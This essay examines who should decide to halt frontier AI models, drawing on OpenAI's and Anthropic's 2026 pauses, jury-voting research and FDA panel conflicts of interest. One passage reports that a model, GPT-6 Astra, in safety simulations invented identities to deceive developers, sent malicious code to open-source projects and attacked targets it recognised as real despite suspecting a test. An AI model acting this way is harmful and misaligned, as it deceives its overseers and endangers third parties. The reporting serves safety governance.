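How bad was it? OpenAI's own description was that the model ["didn't quite meet the bar"](placeholder)

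CBS News reported OpenAI's halt in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Baronchelli pointed out that the published information did not show how likely the model was to cause harm. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether the decision was close or obvious, or rule out a false halt.

The predecessor is also an awkward standard for comparison, because it had safety problems of its own. Halting GPT-6.1 kept a worse model from the public but left GPT-6 Astra on the market. On the day of the halt, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. Jackson describes attacks in which the model invented identities to deceive developers and sent malicious code to open-source projects. It often seemed to detect that it was in a simulation, but it also attacked targets that it had itself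 described as real.

OpenAI kept the base model and planned to build later versions of GPT-6 on it while it worked on the failings. Barez warned that training a model to do better on the test that exposed a problem does not necessarily fix the cause. A committee reviewing the successor would need results from tests the developer had not trained against.

The decision came a day before OpenAI's developer event, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson expected people to call it a publicity stunt, but noted that investors had been reacting badly to talk of safety problems, so such a stunt would be expensive.

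Jain gave the reasons for the decision, but she may not have made it. Of the four halts, this one fits most clearly within the Safety and Security Committee's published powers, which cover releases. The committee may have refused to approve the model, or managers may have withdrawn it before any review. If managers withdrew it because they expected a refusal, the committee influenced the outcome without voting, and that influence would not appear in a count of its formal delays.

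### Anthropic's announcements of 30 November

Amodei's essay of 30 November covered halts at all three stages: training, internal use and release. The halts had different triggers, and some press coverage confused them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes the six weeks as a delay to a public release. The passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shows that the delay applied to pretraining.

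According to Amodei, Anthropic delayed pretraining because it had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models, not because of an incident. It wanted time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights (the learned settings that someone would need to steal to copy it). Anthropic paused general releases because it had found that its misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests, were not good enough for more capable models. Johnson also quotes Amodei as saying that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.

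Research continued throughout, although Anthropic reassigned some of the researchers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others.

A six-week halt to pretraining may delay dangerous capabilities by much less than six weeks, mainly because research continues. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, cites a median estimate of two to three days from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, though Lifland thinks this is slightly too low. In the same forecasting model, Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for capabilities research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if the company kept to it throughout a period of rapid AI-driven progress. The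 forecasting model is speculative, but the reasoning behind it is sound, because a developer can often shift people and computing power to whatever the halt does not cover.

A reader of StanislavKrym's post raised the related doubt that the "delay" might be part of the normal cycle, since Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend the time on later stages of training anyway. Another reader replied that a false public statement of this kind would probably provoke a whistleblower. Neither had inside evidence. An outside body with access to the training schedule could settle the question quickly.

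Amodei wrote that "we recently decided" to raise the standard, but did not say who "we" were. He announced and defended the decision, but there is no public record of whether the board voted on it.

### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic has no publicly known committee that votes on each model. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks, has relied on named officers. Under the version that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision on whether a model's safeguards were adequate. The board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, so the 2024 version is better evidence of how the company decided in the past than of what happened in November 2026.

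The third version, from February 2026, makes a commitment to delay depend partly on whether Anthropic has a significant lead over its competitors, so the decision-makers have to judge how close competitors are as well as how dangerous the model is. Two people who agree about the danger could still disagree about whether the policy requires a halt if only one of them thinks a rival is close behind. Amodei presented the November delay as voluntary, so it is not evidence that the policy forced the company to stop.

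The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a small group of people with no financial stake in Anthropic. The company created it in 2023 and gave it a special class of shares that would gradually give it the right to elect a majority of the directors. Christiano was one of the first trustees. Under the terms announced in 2023, a large enough supermajority of the other shareholders could change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

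OpenAI's committee can stop a particular release, whereas Anthropic's trust only chooses some of the directors who supervise the executives making that decision. If the trustees thought Anthropic was about to release a dangerous model, they could express concern, but their formal remedy would be to change the board, and the model might be public before new directors had any effect.

Its advantage is that choosing better people can reduce both kinds of error. A board that voted like the five-member committee described earlier, with a quota of three, would halt 83.7% of dangerous models and 16.3% of safe ones. If a trust replaced three of the five members with people who are right 80% of the time, the figures would be 90.8% and 9.2%.

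That assumes the trustees can recognise good judgement, which is difficult when false halts are almost never discovered. Caution may be easier to recognise. Directors who are more willing to halt but no better at reading the evidence would have much the same effect as a lower quota.

A committee that votes on models and a body that appoints the decision-makers also have different weaknesses. Managers can bypass a voting committee by not referring a case to it. They cannot bypass an appointing body this way, but the directors it appoints may come to depend on managers for information or to share the managers' view of the competition. A developer could have both bodies, with independent trustees appointing the members of a committee that votes on releases.

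### Whether a company should decide at all

Jackson approved of the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra but objects to a company making it, because a company gains financially from having the best model on the market, and even if one developer behaves well, its competitors may use the delay to overtake it. He wants governments to assess models and decide whether they are safe enough to release.

Many people inside the companies accept part of this. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes intense competitive pressure on each company and country not to slow down alone. Their acknowledgment of this pressure matters because they would have to carry out a voluntary halt. They asked the US government to support international work on ways to slow the whole frontier, but did not commit themselves to a government veto over individual models.

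Amodei goes further in the passage that Lifland quotes, proposing that the government be able to block a model's commercial release, internal training and internal use when it poses an unacceptable risk to the public. He wants a well-defined process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Johnson reports that Amodei suggested a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could have the power to decide when a pause is warranted.

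Lifland supports the power but doubts that any process could avoid contested judgements, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He expects many problems with government control but prefers it to trusting companies to weigh the public's risks against their own benefits. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests a more precise standard, in which licensed outsiders would estimate each company's risk and the government would set a maximum, such as a 1% existential risk per month. The group admits that this would take longer to prepare and might be hard to do competently. It would also still need a voting rule, because assessors would disagree about whether the risk was 0.5% or 2% and somebody would have to combine their estimates.

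These proposals also differ in what happens if officials do nothing. Under Jackson's, a model would presumably stay unreleased until a government approved it, while a power to block lets the model go ahead unless officials act in time. ABC News reported another of Amodei's ideas, to block models above certain capability thresholds unless safety and security have improved to match. That is closer to requiring approval, but only for models above the thresholds.

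The argument for leaving the decision with the company is that it knows more about the model and can act faster. OpenAI's staff found the faults in GPT-6.1 in internal tests, before any outsider had used the model. They could shut down risky jobs immediately after the Hugging Face breach without asking anyone's permission. A government committee that had to be briefed, meet and vote would have been slower, and might not have known what to ask.

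This is a strong argument for letting staff stop a dangerous activity immediately, but a much weaker one for giving them sole control over releases. OpenAI dropped GPT-6.1 before its planned October launch, and a few weeks is enough time to show test results to an outside panel. Staff could therefore keep the power to halt immediately while outsiders help decide whether to restart the activity or release the model. Inside knowledge also helps less if staff miss the significance of what they see, as they did during the breach.

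Some outsiders are now getting more of that knowledge. Anthropic has given evaluators from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture what Amodei calls "employee-like access". He wants the law to require such arrangements at every frontier developer. In the version Lifland quotes, the evaluators would assess whether safety practices were adequate and check that they worked as described, but would not vote on a halt. Their findings could make a committee much better informed if they go to the committee as well as to management.

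Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports the objection that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up, and Amodei accepts that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. This objection concerns how long a halt can last more than who should order it. A government is probably better placed to estimate the lead, since it has intelligence services and owns no shares in the developer, though it may have political reasons to exaggerate the danger of falling behind.

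### The charge of regulatory capture

In September 2026 the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX all endorsed a slower pace of AI development within one day. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, responded by daring OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the call for a slowdown was "just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election-season manoeuvre. Regulatory capture happens when an industry bends regulation to serve its own interests, for example by supporting rules that its smaller competitors cannot afford to follow.

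Amodei (2026) had anticipated the accusation in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, the essay that began the exchange. He wrote that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn the same accusation before. Critics at a Fudan University research centre in Shanghai have made a similar point, arguing in an analysis that Anthropic has built a narrative about AI safety that strengthens its market position.

The November announcements count in Anthropic's favour by Sacks's test, because the company acted before any law required it to. Amodei's legislative proposals are also not what one would expect from a company seeking protection. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes him in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from liability for harm.

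But the voluntary steps are small. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the race to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h, and thinks the 14-day wait amounts to slowing to 85. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is poor evidence of why people bought, but it suggests that a modest halt need not hurt the company that announces it. Anthropic would have shown more commitment by accepting a long delay that clearly helped a competitor.

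Several of the academics who welcomed OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 worried about who would write the rules. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield wanted governments, not AI companies, to lead on regulation. Barez asked how outside evaluators could assess these systems without companies capturing the process for their own benefit. Even if a developer is sincere, an evaluator who depends on it for access, and perhaps for the next contract, has a reason to be agreeable. A law requiring evaluators would better protect their independence if someone other than the developer chose and paid them.

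<!-- Editor: in "The model OpenAI did not release", the quotation "didn't quite meet the bar" carries a stray link target, "(placeholder)", and square brackets. Please delete both; the quotation itself is correct. -->

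## Majority, unanimity and single-member vetoes in jury experiments

Jury research offers the closest evidence on voting rules, because a jury, like a safety committee, is a small group that makes a yes-or-no decision on incomplete evidence. The calculations for the five-member committee assumed that each member votes according to her own evidence, but a juror who wants the right verdict may have good reason to vote against hers.

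### When a single vote matters

Suppose three jurors must all vote guilty to convict. The defendant is as likely to be guilty as innocent, and the jurors consider a wrongful conviction and a wrongful acquittal equally bad. Each has seen a separate piece of evidence that points the right way 70% of the time, and they cannot talk to each other. One juror's evidence points to innocence. How should she vote?

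Her vote changes the verdict only when both of the others vote guilty, because a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. If the others are voting sincerely, both have seen evidence of guilt, which outweighs her one piece of evidence for innocence. The defendant is then 70% likely to be guilty, so she should vote guilty.

The other two can reason in the same way, though. If everyone ignored their evidence, a guilty vote would tell her nothing, and she should go back to trusting what she saw. The stable outcome lies in between. Jurors with evidence of guilt always vote guilty, and jurors with evidence of innocence do so just often enough that neither vote is better for them. In a jury of n people whose evidence is right with probability p, call that frequency s. It solves

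(1 − p) × [p + (1 − p)s]ⁿ⁻¹ = p × [(1 − p) + ps]ⁿ⁻¹

The left side is the chance that, if the defendant is guilty, one juror sees evidence of innocence and all the others vote guilty. The right side is the same chance if the defendant is innocent. With p at 70%, s is 31.4% in a jury of three and 65.1% in a jury of six.

| Jury and rule | Innocent defendants convicted | Guilty defendants convicted |
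|---|---|---|
| Three jurors, two votes to convict | 21.6% | 78.4% |
| Three, unanimity, sincere voting | 2.7% | 34.3% |
| Three, unanimity, strategic voting | 14.1% | 50.1% |
| Six jurors, four votes to convict | 7.0% | 74.4% |
| Six, unanimity, sincere voting | 0.1% | 11.8% |
| Six, unanimity, strategic voting | 18.6% | 51.5% |

In the jury of six, strategic voting makes unanimity convict more innocent people and fewer guilty ones than a four-vote rule. *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998) is well known for this result. It also shows that a larger jury can convict more innocent people under unanimity. In this example, the share of innocent people convicted rises to 20.7% with twelve jurors and approaches 22.7% as the jury grows, while under majority rule it falls towards zero. Economists sometimes call this the Jury Paradox, as in *Feddersen and Pesendorfer meet Ellsberg*.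 It does not apply to a jury of three, where unanimity still protects the innocent better than a majority rule does, even if everyone votes strategically.

### What happened in the laboratory

Guarnaschelli, McKelvey and Palfrey (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the theory by comparing majority rule with unanimity in groups of three and six. Participants had to work out which of two jars they had been assigned, and each privately saw one ball, whose colour indicated the right jar 70% of the time. Some groups held a non-binding poll before the real vote.

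People voted strategically. Under unanimity and without a poll, participants whose ball pointed to "innocence" voted to convict about 36% of the time in groups of three and 48% in groups of six. The theory predicts 31% and 65%, so the rate rose with group size as predicted, but by less.

Contrary to the prediction, unanimity produced fewer wrongful convictions than majority rule in the larger groups. This is mostly because a conviction under unanimity requires all six jurors to vote guilty, so a modest shortfall in strategic voting greatly reduces convictions. If jurors with evidence of innocence vote guilty 48% of the time instead of 65%, and the others always vote guilty, the jury convicts 6.6% of innocent defendants instead of 18.6%. It also convicts only 36% of guilty defendants. Guarnaschelli and colleagues could explain both the individual votes and the verdicts with a model in which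 people sometimes make mistakes, especially when a mistake has small consequences.

The ordinary intuition that unanimity prevents convictions of both the guilty and the innocent therefore predicted group decisions better than the theory did. This gives some support to predicting a committee's behaviour from its quota, but the participants were strangers looking at coloured balls, and an experienced committee might learn to reason more strategically.

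A committee would also normally talk before it votes. In *An Experimental Study of Collective Deliberation*, Goeree and Yariv (2011) ran a similar experiment with groups of nine, again with 70% accurate evidence, and let some groups chat freely. They compared a simple majority, a two-thirds majority and unanimity. In some groups all members wanted the same thing, and in others the members' interests conflicted.

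Without discussion, the three rules led to clearly different outcomes, roughly as theory predicts. Discussion greatly reduced these differences and improved decisions under every rule. Participants mostly sent their messages to the whole group and were honest about what they had seen. Jurors who share evidence this way can count it directly instead of guessing what a colleague's vote would imply. They also tend to end up agreeing, and a unanimous group reaches the same verdict whether the rule requires five votes or nine.

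This is the most relevant of the jury experiments for a safety committee, and it suggests that the quota may matter less than the five-member table implies. But chatting about a coloured ball takes almost no time or effort. If discussion takes weeks of a part-time director's time, members may stop talking as soon as they have enough votes, and then the quota matters again. The participants also started with separate evidence, unlike committee members who have all read the same briefing.

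It is unclear whether unanimity encourages people to share what they know. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity did not seem to promote discussion as well as some people had thought. Mathis (2011) describes a model by Austen-Smith and Feddersen in which unanimity is worse than other rules at getting members to reveal everything they know, then shows that the ranking can reverse if members can support their statements with verifiable evidence. A safety committee partly meets this condition, because members can show colleagues a test transcript, but a specialist's sense that a model's good behaviour looks rehearsed is harder to verify.

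*An Experimental Study of Strategic Voting and Accuracy of Verdicts* (Anderson, Holt and colleagues, 2022) compared juries that vote simultaneously with juries that vote in turn. This comparison tests the effect of voting order, not the number of votes required for a verdict.

### Unanimity to halt and unanimity to release

The jury result is easy to apply to AI the wrong way round, because "the committee must be unanimous" could mean that all members must agree to halt the model or that all must agree to let it continue.

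| Rule | What one member can do alone | If members disagree | Error that strategic voting makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| All must agree to halt | Let the model go ahead | The model goes ahead | False halt |
| All must agree to release | Halt the model | The model stays halted | Missed halt |

Conviction in a jury corresponds to whichever committee decision needs everyone's agreement. If all members must agree to release a model, then releasing a dangerous one is like convicting an innocent defendant. The worry is that members will vote for release even when they are alarmed by the model themselves.

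The earlier committee of five shows how large this effect might be. Its members are each right 70% of the time, 20% of the models they review are dangerous, and a missed halt is twenty times as bad as a false one. If all five must agree to release, an alarmed member decides the outcome only when the other four have voted to release. If those four voted sincerely, hers is the only alarm, and the model has a 1.9% chance of being dangerous. That is below the 4.8% threshold for halting, so she should vote to release.

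When all members reason this way, they suppress about one alarm in seven in equilibrium. The committee then releases 1.1% of dangerous models, up from 0.2% under sincere voting, and 22.8% of safe models, up from 16.8%. The veto becomes only slightly less strict because members who fear a missed halt suppress few alarms.

The opposite rule requires all five members to agree to halt. Sincere members would let 83.2% of dangerous models through. Strategic members would assume that everyone else had voted to halt, since otherwise their vote could not matter. At these costs they would vote to halt whatever they had seen, and the committee would stop every model. The experiments suggest that real people would fall somewhere between the two, which makes the rule difficult to predict as well as to defend.

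A committee can avoid most of this trouble by choosing a quota that suits how it weighs the harm of halting a safe model against the harm of missing a dangerous one. In this example the best quota was two votes to halt. A member's vote then matters only when exactly one of the other four has raised an alarm. In that case the chance of danger is 9.7% if she is alarmed too, which is high enough to halt, and 1.9% if she is not, which is too low. Her best vote is therefore the sincere one either way. A badly chosen quota has the second disadvantage of giving members a reason to stop reporting what they think.

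### What to do when members disagree

In the jury model, a single vote to acquit frees the defendant. Real juries that must be unanimous can usually also hang, which may lead to a new trial. Peter Coughlan's reply to Feddersen and Pesendorfer, *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* (1997), adds either hung juries or communication between jurors to the model. With either addition, sincere voting is stable under fairly general conditions, and unanimity then avoids error better than any other rule.

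With the possibility of a new trial, a juror's vote now matters in two situations. If everyone else has voted guilty, her vote to acquit leads to a new trial instead of freeing the defendant. If everyone else has voted to acquit, her guilty vote also leads to a new trial. So she has much less reason to override her own evidence.

Suppose a committee of three needs unanimity either to release a model or to halt it, and runs fresh tests whenever it splits. If each member is right 70% of the time, all three agree on the right answer in 34.3% of rounds, agree on the wrong one in 2.7%, and split in 63.0%. When they finally agree, they are right 92.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a single majority vote. But agreement takes an average of 2.7 rounds, and the gain depends on each round producing new evidence, because showing members the same test results again would mostly tire them.

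The default still matters while the new tests run. If the model stays in use during that time, every split is a temporary missed halt. If it is off, every split is a temporary false halt whenever the model turns out to be safe. A committee should choose the default before it sees the model, because members who already want a release or a halt will favour the default that matches.

The same goes for a time limit, because without one, a member who prefers the default can keep asking for another round and get that outcome without gaining a vote.

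A member should sometimes abstain because a colleague knows far more. In the earlier example of two members who are right 60% of the time and one who is right 90% of the time, a majority is right 79.2% of the time. If the two weaker members abstain and only votes cast count, the committee is right 90% of the time, like its expert. If the rule requires two votes regardless of how many members abstain, the expert cannot meet it alone, so the default stands. A committee that wants members to abstain when a colleague knows more should count only votes cast, but require a minimum attendance so that one person does not decide by accident.

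### One approval or several

Several people may also review a model before it reaches a committee. *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) compares committees with two other ways of approving a project: a hierarchy, where the project needs approval at each level as it moves up, and a polyarchy, where any one person can approve it.

When a release must pass a testing team, an executive and a safety committee, the approval process is a hierarchy. If each of the three is right 70% of the time and judges independently, 2.7% of dangerous models and 34.3% of safe ones get through. If any one could approve the release alone, 65.7% of dangerous models and 97.3% of safe ones would get through.

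A company can create a polyarchy by accident. If any one of several teams can restart a suspended evaluation, it will restart when the least worried team wants it to, however careful the others are. The same thing happens when a manager who is refused by one reviewer can ask another.

The hierarchy makes the same decisions as a three-member committee that needs unanimity to release, but with less work, because the first rejection ends the review. In this example, the hierarchy needs an average of 1.4 reviews for a dangerous model and 2.2 for a safe one, while the committee always needs three. The calculation assumes that people judge equally well in either arrangement. In practice, a testing team may be less careful if it knows that two more checks follow, as may a committee that reviews last and knows that two checks have already taken place.

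Sah and Stiglitz also found that when reviewers are as likely to approve a bad project as to reject a good one, a committee should require more than a majority for approval if the expected loss from bad projects exceeds the expected gain from good ones. If one model in five is dangerous and a missed halt is twenty times as bad as a false one, the loss is five times the gain. Release should then need more than a majority, which agrees with the earlier result that four of the five members should have to approve. If only one model in twenty is dangerous, the loss and the gain are almost equal, and a majority is enough.

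The best rule moves closer to a majority as the committee grows. If one model in five is dangerous and the costs are the same, a committee of five should require four votes (80%) to approve a release, while a committee of 21 should require only twelve (57%). Majority rule is therefore a worse default for small committees than for large ones.

### Whether members do the reading

Each member's accuracy, treated as fixed so far, depends on how much effort they make, and the voting rule can affect that effort.

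Evidence that one member gathers helps the whole committee, but only that member does the work. Members will therefore gather less than they should, as Persico points out in *Committee Design with Endogenous Information* (2004). He finds that requiring near-unanimity to change the status quo can be best only if each member's information is accurate enough. His earlier paper, *Consensus and the Accuracy of Signals* (2000), reports that this result holds even when members differ from one another.

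The logic is that a member has little reason to study a question if her vote is unlikely to decide it. In the committee of five, with one model in five dangerous and everyone voting sincerely, a given member's vote is decisive in the following share of cases:

| Votes needed to halt | How often one member's vote is decisive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 19.4% |
| 2 | 34.4% |
| 3 | 26.5% |
| 4 | 14.3% |
| 5 | 5.5% |

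If all five members must agree to halt, a member who skips the reading would change the outcome at most about one time in eighteen. This problem is smaller when members are very accurate. If each of the five is right 95% of the time, all five are right in 77% of cases, so each can expect the others to agree with her and her own vote to count.

These figures leave out how much is at stake, and a conscientious member may read everything anyway. But the figures suggest that the quota of two, which fitted the costs in the earlier example, also gives members the most reason to prepare.

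*Deliberating Collective Decisions*, by Chan, Lizzeri and colleagues, is more favourable to unanimity. In its model, committee members gather evidence together until enough of them are ready to decide. A stricter voting rule then leads to longer deliberation and more accurate decisions, while under majority rule a few impatient members may cause the committee to decide early.

The two theoretical models differ mainly in who investigates the AI model. Persico's fits committee members who each study it privately before they vote. The one by Chan and colleagues fits a committee that asks staff for more tests, since one member's request informs everyone and takes her very little effort. OpenAI's committee seems to work at least partly in this second way, judging by what Zico Kolter has said about requests for information delaying models. A strict rule for release would probably encourage such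 a committee to investigate more than it would discourage it.

Who sits on the committee also affects how hard its members look for evidence. Zhao (2018), in *Heterogeneity and Unanimity*, finds that under a given rule, a committee gathers more information when its members disagree more strongly. In his model, a designer who can choose both the members and the rule would require unanimity and appoint one moderately biased member, whose vote is decisive, and others strongly opposed to her, who supply the information. A theoretical model alone doesn't justify staffing a real committee this way, but it is an argument for appointing people who expect to disagree about AI risk, since someone who hopes to change a colleague's mind has a reason to find evidence.

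### Should one member be able to halt a model?

The simplest argument for a single-member veto is that a missed halt may be extremely harmful. In the standard example, one alarm among five independent members justifies a halt only if a missed halt is more than 51 times as bad as a false one. Some people would put the ratio far higher for a model that might escape its developer's control.

A veto is also easier to justify when the members' evidence overlaps. Suppose one member has examined a model herself and is alarmed, while the other four rely on a single briefing that found no problem. Their four votes to release count as only one piece of evidence, which her alarm cancels out. The chance of danger returns to its starting value of 20%, more than four times the threshold at twenty to one, yet majority rule would release the model.

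A veto would also stop most safe models, which would give the developer a strong incentive to appoint members who never object or to send the committee fewer models.

A veto also makes the outcome depend heavily on the most cautious member. Suppose each of five members independently raises a false alarm about 10% of safe models. A veto stops 41.0% of safe models, and a majority rule stops 0.9%. If somebody who raises an alarm about 60% of safe models replaces one of the five, a veto stops 73.8% and a majority rule stops 3.3%. Because one appointment can change a committee's decisions this much under a veto, both sides of a dispute about AI risk would fight over every seat.

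Whether one member's alarm justifies a halt depends largely on how long the halt lasts. Suppose a missed halt is twenty times as harmful as a full false halt, and a false two-week halt does a tenth as much harm as a full one. The missed halt is then two hundred times as harmful as the false two-week halt. That is well above the threshold of 51, so a lone alarm justifies a two-week halt, provided that two weeks is long enough to find the problem. It doesn't justify cancelling the release, because twenty is below 51. A committee could let any member impose a short halt, require more votes to extend it, and limit how often one member can halt the same model without new evidence.

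A member who has a veto may still hesitate to use it. When four colleagues want to release a model and one does not, everybody knows who is holding it up. She may also give in for a good reason, because disagreement from four independent colleagues is evidence that she is wrong. Observers, and perhaps the member herself, would find it hard to tell this from giving in to pressure.

One way to tell the difference is to ask people privately afterwards. *A Jury of One* draws on questionnaires from about 3,500 jurors in four large urban courts, who reported their individual opinions and preferred verdicts after their trials. A safety committee could likewise ask each member to record privately, after every decision, how she would have decided alone. If members often say they would have halted a model that the committee unanimously released, they have a formal veto but are afraid to use it.

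## Conflicts of interest in votes by US drug panels

Courts keep people with a stake in the verdict off juries. Technical committees can rarely be as strict, because many experts have worked for the companies involved. Paul Christiano, for instance, worked for OpenAI before he joined its committee.

The best evidence on how conflicts of interest affect votes comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides what medicines companies may sell in the country. For difficult decisions, it asks a panel of outside experts to discuss the drug in public and vote. Researchers can compare members' votes with their disclosed conflicts of interest because the transcripts record both. A vote against a drug roughly corresponds to a vote to halt a model's release.

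### The painkiller vote of 2005

In February 2005, two FDA panels met jointly for three days to consider Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex, three related painkillers that appeared to raise the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Merck had withdrawn Vioxx the previous September, but Pfizer was still selling the other two. For each drug, a majority of the 32 members voted that it should be on sale.

According to CBS News' *Was Painkiller Panel Stacked?*, The New York Times reported a week later that ten of the members had recently consulted for Merck, Pfizer or Novartis, which was seeking approval for a similar drug. The table shows their votes separately from the other members' votes, using the figures in California Healthline's *10 Members of FDA Advisory Committee on COX-2 Inhibitors Had Past Ties*.

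| Question | Whole panel | Ten members with ties | Other 22 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep Celebrex on sale? | 31–1 | 10–0 | 21–1 |
| Keep Bextra on sale? | 17–13, two abstentions | 9–1 | 8–12, two abstentions |
| Let Vioxx return? | 17–15 | 9–1 | 8–14 |

Without the ten members who had conflicts of interest, the panel would have voted to take Bextra off the market and to keep Vioxx off it. Chance is unlikely to explain this, because if conflicts had no effect on the votes, nine or more of the ten would have voted to allow Vioxx back only about 0.6% of the time.

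The recount does not show what a panel without ties would have decided. The FDA would presumably have appointed other people in place of the ten, who may also have persuaded some of their colleagues during three days of discussion. According to the NZ Herald, the FDA responded that it had screened the members under the same ethics guidelines as for its other panels.

In April the FDA went against the panel on Bextra and asked Pfizer to withdraw the drug. The agency said it had considered the panel's votes but judged the drug's overall balance of risk and benefit to be unfavourable. Pfizer suspended sales (California Healthline, *Pfizer Suspends Sales of Bextra Amid Broader Efforts by FDA*). Celebrex stayed on the market, but Pfizer had to commit to a long-term safety study. Merck's head of research had hinted at the hearing that Vioxx might return. The company then said its position had not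 changed (Healio, 2005).

The outcomes for all three drugs therefore matched the recount. *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* (Jenkins and Seligman, 2005), the FDA's decision memo, bases its conclusions on a review of the medical data, so the match does not mean that the FDA discounted the ten votes.

### Was the painkiller vote typical?

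The vote became famous because the recount reversed it, so it is a poor guide to how often recounts reverse votes. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined 221 meetings of the FDA's drug panels from 2001 to 2004. At least one voting member disclosed a conflict at 73% of the meetings. Recusals made up only 1% of appearances.

The researchers could analyse a yes-or-no vote for 76 meetings about particular products. They found no relationship between the share of members with conflicts and the result. Removing everyone with a conflict would not have changed any outcome.

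Excluding members with conflicts of interest would often have changed the margin, making it less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight. Part of this apparent bias is arithmetic. If a panel votes 12–0 for a drug, removing any member reduces the margin, whatever that member's motives.

A better test compares members with and without conflicts at the same meeting, so that both groups are voting on the same drug. Lurie and colleagues did this for the meetings where members disagreed and combined the results into a relative risk. A relative risk of 1.10 means that members with conflicts were 10% more likely to vote for the drug, for example if 66% of them voted for it and 60% of the other members did.

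The FDA later paid a consultancy, Eastern Research Group, to repeat the study on a larger sample. *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009) added later years and panels on medical devices and biological products such as vaccines. It covered 172 votes, including 74 from the first study. Brackets show 95% confidence intervals.

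| Company to which the member had a tie | Relative risk, 2001–2004 | Relative risk, 2001–March 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| The drug's maker | 0.74 (0.39–1.39) | 0.85 (0.66–1.10) |
| A competitor | 1.20 (1.12–1.28) | 1.13 (0.98–1.29) |
| Either | 1.10 (1.03–1.17) | 1.07 (0.95–1.21) |

In the larger sample, all three intervals include 1, the value for no difference. Ackerley and colleagues did find an effect of ties to competitors when they ran a simulation on the same votes. Members with these ties cast 95 votes for the product, compared with about 82 expected from how their colleagues voted.

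This time, removing members with conflicts changed seven of 139 outcomes, or 5%. Six of the seven involved an even split, either before or after the removal. The only complete reversal was a 9–6 vote in 2007 that the benefits of FluMist, a nasal flu vaccine, would exceed its risks for certain young children. The 65 unanimous votes could hardly have changed, and removing members with conflicts changed 9.5% of the other 74. So the painkiller meeting was unusual, though close votes do sometimes depend on members with conflicts.

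In the table, members with a stake in a competitor were, if anything, more favourable to the drug, although their financial interest should have made them want it to fail. The FDA took this as evidence that members tend to vote against their financial interests. Lurie and colleagues suggested instead that a tie to any drug company may go with a favourable attitude to the industry.

Screening is another likely reason. The FDA tries to exclude people with the most serious conflicts before they can vote, so the studies mostly measure small ones. In the data that Ackerley and colleagues collected, 83% of consulting ties were worth $10,000 or less. These results are therefore weak evidence of how a director with a large shareholding in an AI developer or one of its suppliers would vote.

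### Ties to one company and ties to several

Both studies put members who had worked only for a drug's maker in the same group as members who had also worked for its rivals. *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees* (Pham-Kanter, 2014) separated them and used a much larger sample of 15,739 votes by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

Members whose only ties were to the maker had 1.49 times the odds of voting in its favour, compared with members who had no ties. Members with ties to both the maker and its competitors had 1.16 times the odds, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Members who had served on advisory boards only for the maker had 4.97 times the odds.

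Odds ratios make differences in voting look larger than they are. If members without ties vote for the maker 60% of the time, an odds ratio of 1.49 means that members with ties do so 69% of the time, and a ratio of 4.97 means 88%. The advisory-board figure of 4.97 is also imprecise, since its p-value of 0.005 implies a confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 15. The effect is probably real but might be much smaller.

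Ties to several companies seemed to matter less, perhaps because someone who works for many companies depends less on any one of them. If the same holds in AI, a researcher who has worked with several developers would be a safer appointment than one who currently advises only the developer whose model is under review. Christiano's past roles at both OpenAI and the trust that oversees Anthropic would then be less of a worry than ties to only one developer.

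The results also depend on how a conflict is defined. *Conflicts of Interest on Committees of Experts* (Cooper and Golec, 2019) found a weak positive relationship between conflicts and votes for approval using the FDA's narrow measure, but a negative and statistically significant one using a broader measure. Simple vote-buying is unlikely to explain both results.

The Searle Civil Justice Institute's *FDA Advisory Committees* (2013) covered 5,719 votes. Experts with conflicts voted for approval 64.2% of the time, and experts without them 62.6%. Removing all members with conflicts would have changed five outcomes, in no consistent direction.

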